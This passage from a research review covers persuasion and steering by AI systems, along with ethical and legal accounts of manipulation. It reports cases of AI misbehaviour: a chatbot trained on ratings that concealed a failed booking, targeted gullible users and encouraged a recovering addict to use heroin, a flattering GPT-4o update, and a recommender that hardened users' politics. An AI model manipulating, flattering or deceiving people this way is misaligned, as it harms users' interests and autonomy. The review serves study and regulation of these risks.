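| Llama imitates about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

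Imitation resembles the rejection fine-tuning that El and Zou used, and its small gain in persuasion could be due to chance. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o increased persuasion more than the researchers' deliberate attempt did, and reduced accuracy far more. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. The March version came out a month before the update that the company withdrew for flattering users, so training on users' approval is one possible cause, but no published evidence links it to the gain in persuasion. If some ordinary training goal did produce the gain, the model would have become more persuasive without anyone intending it.

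False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they packed the conversation with facts and evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that accuracy may fall because a model trying to do this runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material.

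The number of facts explains less of the reward model's success, though. Across the instructions the researchers gave the models, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest presumably came from something else it had learned to reward, such as relevance or tone.

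Giving the system information about the person, such as age, party and initial opinion, added a surprisingly small 0.43 points on average. This is evidence against the popular fear of arguments tailored to each voter. It is weaker evidence about the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which used notes on its users to find the gullible ones, because the system here had no such notes.

This experiment is the closest anyone has published to learned political persuasion. The researchers chose which opinion to change and told the chatbot to change it, but the system learned from people's reactions which replies would work. It had only one round of learning, because the researchers never retrained the reward model on conversations it had shaped. They think the gain is probably a lower bound, since the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instructions.

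### Signatures instead of opinions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what 14,779 UK adults did, rather than what they said they thought. Most of them talked for about seven minutes with a model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that had been told to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The petitions covered causes such as voting reform, nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. A control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked to sign.

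Talking with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used different strategies and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that newer models persuade better. In the first experiment, people who talked with the chatbot also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on signing were at least as large as many in earlier trials of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing.

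The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero, but with so few data points, a fairly strong link is still possible. By a standard approximation, the confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the interval for the second is wider.

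The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, adding 23.7.

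The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation.

So the choice of reward would matter a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign can hold 1,000 conversations. Talking to a supporter raises the chance of a signature by 25 percentage points and their support for the cause by 2 points. Talking to anyone else raises the chance of a signature by 5 percentage points and their support by 12 points. A system rewarded for changing opinions would target the unconvinced and bring in 50 extra signatures, while one rewarded for signatures would target supporters and bring in 250, but barely change public opinion.

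A company that trained on surveys taken after each chat would therefore teach its system the wrong strategies for getting people to act. The system could still do harm, since even the worst strategy for signatures raised signing by 16 points. A company could also skip the survey and train on what people did. A platform like the one behind the emails on gas heaters would know who had agreed to send a message, and it could use that alone as the reward. Such a system would still steer people, because it would change what they do, but it might not have to change what they want.

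### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Comparisons with ordinary people don't show whether AI is more persuasive than skilled persuaders. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader in live text chats, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

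| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasion could have been due to chance.

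The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

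The lead thus seems to come from volume, with little sign of special insight into people. The rules of the chat may have widened it, since the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. Much of the lead might vanish in a phone call, where nobody can deliver 300 words in an instant. But software that only ties with a coached champion would still be very useful to a campaign, which could run thousands of copies at once.

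The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Claude Opus 4.6 tried the same, with instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised about 6 pence more per person and the AI about 17 pence more, nearly three times as much. A revised version of the paper gives 6.6 and 21.3 pence. The ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 0 to 13 pence. The AI's lead of 11 pence is more certain, with an interval from 6 to 15. Participants were also giving away small sums they had only just received, and the canvassers, who normally work in person, had to type.

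### Candidates and ballots

The main evidence on elections comes from *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which AI models argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted people's preferences more than traditional video adverts typically do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, they shifted even people who preferred the other candidate, with pro-Trump models moving Harris voters towards Trump and vice versa.

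Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not appear in real political settings. It isn't clear whether the experimental setting made participants harder or easier to persuade. A warning puts people on guard, but someone who has agreed to an experiment may also listen more patiently than they would at home.

A later comparison, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that seven recent models were also more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, this time on two policy issues. The models did much better when they argued for a policy than against it. On both issues, the Democratic position was in favour, so the result can't show whether people are easier to win over to Democratic positions or to new policies.

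None of these experiments observed a vote. Researchers can ask people how they intend to vote, but ballots are secret, and the petition results suggest that a change in what people say may not carry over to what they do. Turnout would be easier to study, because American states record who voted. Turnout data would also give a learning system far more feedback than lobbying does. A lobbying platform would need thousands of campaigns to test one small change of tactics, but a chatbot could get as many outcomes from a single election by talking to a few thousand voters.

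### How much remains months later

In the experiments on political issues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect in the election experiments remained after more than a month.

The effect keeps fading. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people from the contests with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. People from the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it. The researchers had not planned the follow-up survey when they registered the experiments,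 and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't.

Because persuasive effects fade, lasting influence is harder to learn as well as harder to achieve. When the difference between two tactics' effects shrinks by some factor, the number of people needed to tell them apart grows by the square of that factor. If that difference fades as fast as the overall effect, a system trained on opinions measured a month after the chat would need about six times as much data as one trained on opinions measured straight after it. A system trained on opinions measured five to ten months later would need about 46 times as much.

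A signature or a vote still counts after the person has forgotten the conversation, so an election campaign needs its effect on voters to last only until polling day. To influence them for longer, it would have to talk to them again. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people tire of them.

### Getting people to talk

The researchers paid everyone in these experiments, which they regard as a serious limitation. In the studies of opinions, participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for about seven on average, so many must have found the conversation at least tolerable. However, they had already sat down to do a survey, whereas a voter can ignore a campaign's message. The long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are probably also the hardest to get people to sit through.

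In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning on both whether a message reaches people and whether people accept it. They concluded that campaigns can currently scale up traditional methods much more easily than chatbot persuasion, and that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

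A chatbot's total effect depends heavily on how many people agree to talk to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign wants to reach a million voters. An advert that 600,000 of them see, and that moves each by 0.2 points, produces a total change of 120,000 points. A chatbot that moves people by 13 points produces only 65,000 if 5 in every 1,000 voters agree to talk. It would match the advert if just over 9 in 1,000 agreed. A campaign could possibly reach that rate, but the people who accept might be the ones with the firmest views, and a chat might move them less than it moved the paid volunteers.

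The limit is weakest for chatbots that people already use. Someone who asks their usual assistant about a tax proposal is already giving it their attention, without an invitation from a campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

A system could also learn to win people's attention. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained their reward model on conversations that people had already agreed to have, so it was not trained to favour messages that would get a stranger to reply. A campaign could instead score its system on everyone it contacted, counting anyone who ignored the message as a failure. Training would then reward opening lines that draw people in as well as arguments that change their minds. The campaign would only need to log who replied and who went on to sign.

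## What steering does to autonomy, and the rules against it

A system that steers people may leave them content. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman called Alice who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, so it learned to soothe her worries, which satisfies her more than being urged to eat well. Alice goes back to fast food without guilt and ends up truly satisfied.

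Many people would still feel that the assistant had wronged Alice. Their objection can't rest on how she feels at the end, so it has to rest on how she came to feel that way or on what she wanted at the start.

### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on how people make decisions. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, and that person is unaware of it and couldn't easily find out. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, and others as pressure that falls short of force.

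Manipulation is hidden, unlike persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why, but a manipulated person may honestly give the wrong reason for their choice. Alice might say she stopped worrying because there was little to worry about, when she actually stopped because the assistant reassured her, which it did because reassurance had scored highly in training.

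A manipulator doesn't have to lie. In an example from Susser and colleagues, a psychiatrist could properly advertise on a health website, but it would be manipulative to show the same advertisement only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. Digital services suit this kind of influence because they record people's vulnerabilities, continually adjust to each person, and become so familiar that people stop noticing them.

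In this account, people are autonomous when they can think through their choices and act on them, and when they endorse, on reflection, the values and aims behind those choices. Hidden influence can undermine both conditions, so Susser and colleagues think that even well-meant manipulation does some harm. They give the example of someone who has fought a bad habit all their life, only for it to disappear overnight. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. The benefit can still outweigh the harm, for example if manipulation is the only way to save someone's life.

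In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Researchers would therefore have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming that it does. Suppose a fake countdown clock hurries a shopper into buying a coat she had already decided to buy. The clock manipulated her, but she still made her own choice. One possible test is to tell people afterwards how a system influenced them and ask whether they stand by what they did. The shopper probably would, but the test could fail for Alice. She might also stand by what she did, because the assistant has changed the wants she would use to judge it.

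The definition of manipulation as hidden influence also has a gap. It requires someone who means to influence the person covertly, and in learned steering there may be no such person. Nobody hid anything from Alice, yet she understands her decision no better than if a con artist had deceived her. If the harm is that she doesn't know why she made that decision, then the harm doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

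### Four marks of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) try to cover manipulation that no designer intended. They don't settle on a definition but discuss four features that a definition might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows that show how the system's choices, the person's state and the reward affect one another. If the arrows lead from the choices through the person's state to the reward, the incentive exists, though the system may never learn to act on it.

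The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated had an incentive to steer users, because partisan users clicked more once their views had hardened. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained also had one, because it could avoid a bad rating for a failed booking by talking the user out of a film festival pass.

Steering can be more or less covert. A person may not know that a system is operating, how its owner trained it, or how it makes a particular choice. The chatbot is the clearer case of covert steering, because it concealed the failed booking and talked about how tiring subtitles can be. A real user of the recommender would know that software was choosing the posts and could see them all, but would probably assume that a run of opposing posts reflected the day's news or an attempt at balance.

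Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues is hard to classify this way, because participants could judge every argument for themselves but the model concealed that it was trying to persuade them. On the account by Susser and colleagues, much would depend on whether the model persuaded them by exploiting a weakness. Giving accurate facts about voting reform doesn't do that, but leading someone through a series of growing commitments might, if it works because people dislike seeming inconsistent.

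Harm is hard to judge because it requires a comparison. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. For a recommender, "without it" could mean a random feed, a feed of the newest posts, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. If the partisans' views would have hardened just as much with the newest posts, the recommender did them less harm than it seems. The chatbot's user may have missed a festival they would have enjoyed. That harm is small, but a popular chatbot could repeat it thousands of times.

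### Who intends what a system has learned

Intent is the hardest of the four to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does. If the definition ignored intent, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random, would wrongly count as a manipulator.

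Ashton's definition of intent draws on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could have chosen other posts, could indirectly observe people's views hardening through their clicks, and benefited from that hardening.

It is much less clear that the recommender foresaw anything. It used Q-learning, so at some point in a session it might value a right-wing post at 12 and a left-wing one at 11. The first number is higher because users who saw right-wing posts at that point later clicked more, but the system makes no separate prediction that their views will harden. Many learned policies are like this. Even when a system contains something like a model of people, as a language model may, researchers can't easily read it.

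Kenton and colleagues take another approach and ask whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose that posts from the opposing side began to soften people's views. A recommender that was still learning would probably stop using them to harden people's views, but one whose policy the company had frozen after training would carry on as before. Only the training process passes this test, so on this view any intent belongs to it. People at the company choose the reward, decide when to retrain and pick which version to release.

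A chatbot can at least write down its reasons, but they may not help. The one Williams and colleagues trained almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The philosopher Marcia Baron has a looser standard that fits these cases well, though Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention it only briefly. She thinks a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. This is easier to apply to a company than to its software. A company is reckless if it rewards a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings, knows that flattery can win them, and releases the chatbot without testing for flattery, even if nobody there wanted it to flatter users. Since OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, chatbot companies can't easily claim they didn't know that flattery can win these ratings.

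### Old wants or new ones

People could know exactly how a system had changed someone and still disagree about whether it had served that person well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the system can help change the score that a person gives to each of its actions.

In one example, an app can show a man called Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Call each decision a day. Bob, as he is at first, gives a day without the videos a score of 10 and a day with them −100. A day of videos turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives further days with videos 100 and days without them −100. If the app stops, he returns to his old self. Over ten days, the totals are:

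| Whose wants count | Never show the videos | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original wants | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's wants on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's wants at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

The app should leave Bob alone if it is judged by what he originally wanted, but it should turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way if it is judged by what he wants each day. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that recommenders trained to maximise total clicks most closely match the day-by-day standard, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished replies is closer to using what they want at the end. If the app is judged by what Bob wants at the end, showing him the videos is the better choice even if it runs for only one day.

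With daily wants, the app has to plan a little further ahead. Over two days, showing the videos scores a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving Bob alone. Over three days, the totals are 100 and 30. A lower score for the first day of videos only delays the result. Even if Bob scored that day at −10,000, showing the videos would have the higher total from day 113. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of models in which the change is permanent. In these models, if the average score is sufficiently higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

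Following Bob's original wants protects him here, but it can also trap people. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the app first learned his wants, it would keep showing him conspiracy videos and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because he would ask for more videos. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's wishes at the start of treatment might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

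Judging an assistant by people's original wants doesn't even rule out changing people. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike the life if he tried it. If his original wants are the standard, an assistant should push him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight standards and find serious flaws in all of them. One uses the wants a person would have developed without the system, which is the idea behind the penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested on recommenders. It allows for natural change, but doesn't encourage a system to help people improve beyond it. Another considers only the immediate effect of each action, so it favours clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust the service less later. The most cautious standard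 allows a system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no system at all, which rules out the videos in Bob's case.

It also rules out an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling, and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has nudged her and she has more energy, she wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't welcome it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues deliberately give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the trainer and the conspiracy app alike. The worked example of a recommender treated a new taste for opera and a slide into conspiracy videos alike in the same way.

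Most people will want to treat the two cases differently, so they need information that the numbers don't include. The account of manipulation as hidden influence suggests checking whether Diana installed the trainer, understands what its nudges are for and can switch it off. If so, it is helping her do something she chose, whereas nobody asked Bob for his consent.

### Influence that people ask for

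Sceptics can fairly object that all communication influences somebody, and that people often seek influence out, as when they take courses or ask friends to talk them out of things. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by AI as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues answer with the example of software that learns which order of maths exercises helps students most. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on it.

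Such software would count as steering in the sense used here, because it changes people in ways that raise its reward. So would an app that learned how to help smokers quit and earned its reward when they did. A ban on systems that shape people's preferences would therefore stop some of the most useful things such systems could do. A ban on appeals to emotion would also go too far. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give smokers no new information, but they aren't clearly manipulative.

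This is a good argument against a general ban, but it doesn't excuse every kind of influence. A smoker who installs a quitting app chooses the aim, knows that the software is trying to change her, and can delete it. She may still tell it to be quiet during a craving. Like Alice's assistant, the app then has an earlier instruction that conflicts with a present wish. She could choose a compromise in advance, such as having the app ask her to wait ten minutes and then do as she says.

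Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people what influence they want. A platform could ask how much time someone would like to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval at the end isn't enough, because Alice and Bob would approve only afterwards, whereas the smoker would probably approve both before and after.

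Requiring approval both times would be a safer rule, but it would exclude changes that people would never have asked for but are glad of. Someone who has come to love opera might have said no to a plan to make them like it. Companies would also have a conflict of interest, since a platform that sells advertising loses money if it helps people stick to the ten minutes a day they say they want to spend on it. And people can approve only what someone can describe to them. The smoker can agree to the app's aim and set limits on it, but she can't agree in advance to a tactic that the software hasn't learned yet.

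### Laws written with human manipulators in mind

Carroll, Chan and colleagues found rules relevant to manipulation in contract, consumer, competition and employment law, among other areas. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has noted that this scattering makes it hard to give a consistent legal account of manipulation.

As of 2023, US financial law treated conduct as market manipulation only if it was intentional, while UK law did not require intent. Suppose a trading program learns by trial and error that it earns more when it places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept. The orders give other traders a false impression of demand. British regulators could act on that effect, while American regulators would also have to show that somebody intended it.

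American consumer law is less strict. Most state and federal laws against deceptive trade practices don't require proof of intent, according to work by Willis that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, but courts still treat it as important evidence. Willis also identifies two practical problems. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, a test that is hard to apply when software has aimed the advertisement at one person at one moment of the day. And a company that personalises everything may produce too many versions to monitor, or to recover when a court asks for them. Outsiders may then have to collect the evidence as it appears, like the volunteers who compared Instacart's prices.

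The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with manipulation by AI directly. To show a breach of the first prohibition in Article 5, a regulator has to establish several things:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
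- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The words "or effect" fit steering that nobody intended, and according to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. The meaning of "purposefully" is less clear. If it refers to what the developers wanted, learned steering could escape the first prohibition unless it used subliminal or deceptive techniques. If it refers to how the technique works, a policy that reliably gets results by exploiting people's weaknesses might be enough. The second prohibition doesn't contain the word. The European Commission's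 February 2025 guidelines on these prohibitions don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

The other requirements would exclude many of the cases in the experiments. Missing a film festival is hardly a significant harm. A chatbot that encourages a recovering addict to take heroin easily meets that requirement, but its owner could argue that the addict was already thinking of taking it, so the chatbot didn't change his decision. Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out users who were gullible or too dependent on it, but the second prohibition lists neither trait. A recommender that gradually hardens people's political views might do each person very little harm, though the preamble says harms can accumulate over time.

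What people would otherwise have decided is also hard to prove. The Act covers groups as well as individuals, so a randomised trial could provide the evidence, but outsiders can rarely run one on a company's live system. They can create fake accounts and record what the system does to them, a method that Carroll, Chan and colleagues call a sock puppet audit. But fake users don't change their minds, so a regulator can learn from the audit which technique the system uses, but not how it affects people.

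The preamble also allows ordinary lawful advertising and psychological treatment, which partly answers the sceptics' objection. Help with quitting smoking would probably be allowed if people have agreed to it and it does them no significant harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. People can use this option without proving intent or harm, so it works equally well whether a company planned the influence or its software learned it.

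A feed without profiling would block the method that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used, because the recommender had to work out each user's politics from their clicks. But such a feed can still learn from everyone's combined clicks which posts keep the average person watching, so it could still steer people as a group. It also helps only those who choose it, and the trial on X suggests that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

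### Publishing what a system is rewarded for

A regulator who doesn't know a system's reward will struggle to guess how the system might change people. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose that developers write a Reward Report before they release a system and update it as they learn how the system behaves. The report would record the reward, the other measures the designers considered, the kinds of feedback the system receives, and the reasons for these choices. Third parties could audit the report, and people could challenge the choices in court.

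Gilbert and colleagues use an imaginary video app to illustrate the choices designers face. The designers could write a simple rule that shows each user recent videos on the topic they most often watch to the end. Users might get bored, so the designers could instead use reinforcement learning and reward the app for total viewing time.

Designers use the template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to record who owns the system, the dates when it will be in use and how far ahead it plans. They must also say what they gain from a system that learns, compared with a fixed model or a rule written by hand. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes other parts of the template, which cover how the system might fail, which outside groups it will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them.

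The entry on planning could be especially useful. If a company reported that its recommender was rewarded for visits over the following month, an auditor would know to look for lasting changes, such as in whom people follow. If the company reported that only the next click counted, that would not rule out lasting changes, because Krueger and colleagues showed that selection between short-sighted learners can still favour those that change their surroundings. A good report would therefore also state how the company chooses between versions of its recommender, and over what period it compares them. The proposal could cover this, since Gilbert and colleagues say that a company's strategic use of ordinary machine learning can amount to "human-driven" reinforcement learning.

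Designers can't describe a change in people in a Reward Report if they haven't discovered it. A report on the booking chatbot would have listed user ratings as the chatbot's reward, but nobody reading it would have predicted the remarks about subtitles. The report might still have led a tester to check what the chatbot does when a booking fails.

The reports would probably help regulators more than users. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets of manipulation isn't enough to neutralise it, because people also need to understand who is manipulating them and how. Gilbert and colleagues intend the reports for trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups.

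Most popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly so that people can't tailor posts to exploit them. Twitter published parts of its algorithm but not the trained weights, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider the most important part for an audit of manipulation. Publishing the reward, meaning what the recommender is trained to maximize, would reveal much less than publishing the weights, and creators on a video site can usually already guess that viewing time matters.

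Reward Reports could also make recklessness easier to prove. If a company had listed flattery as a likely failure in its report and then released its chatbot without testing for it, a court could judge the company reckless without finding any intention in the software.
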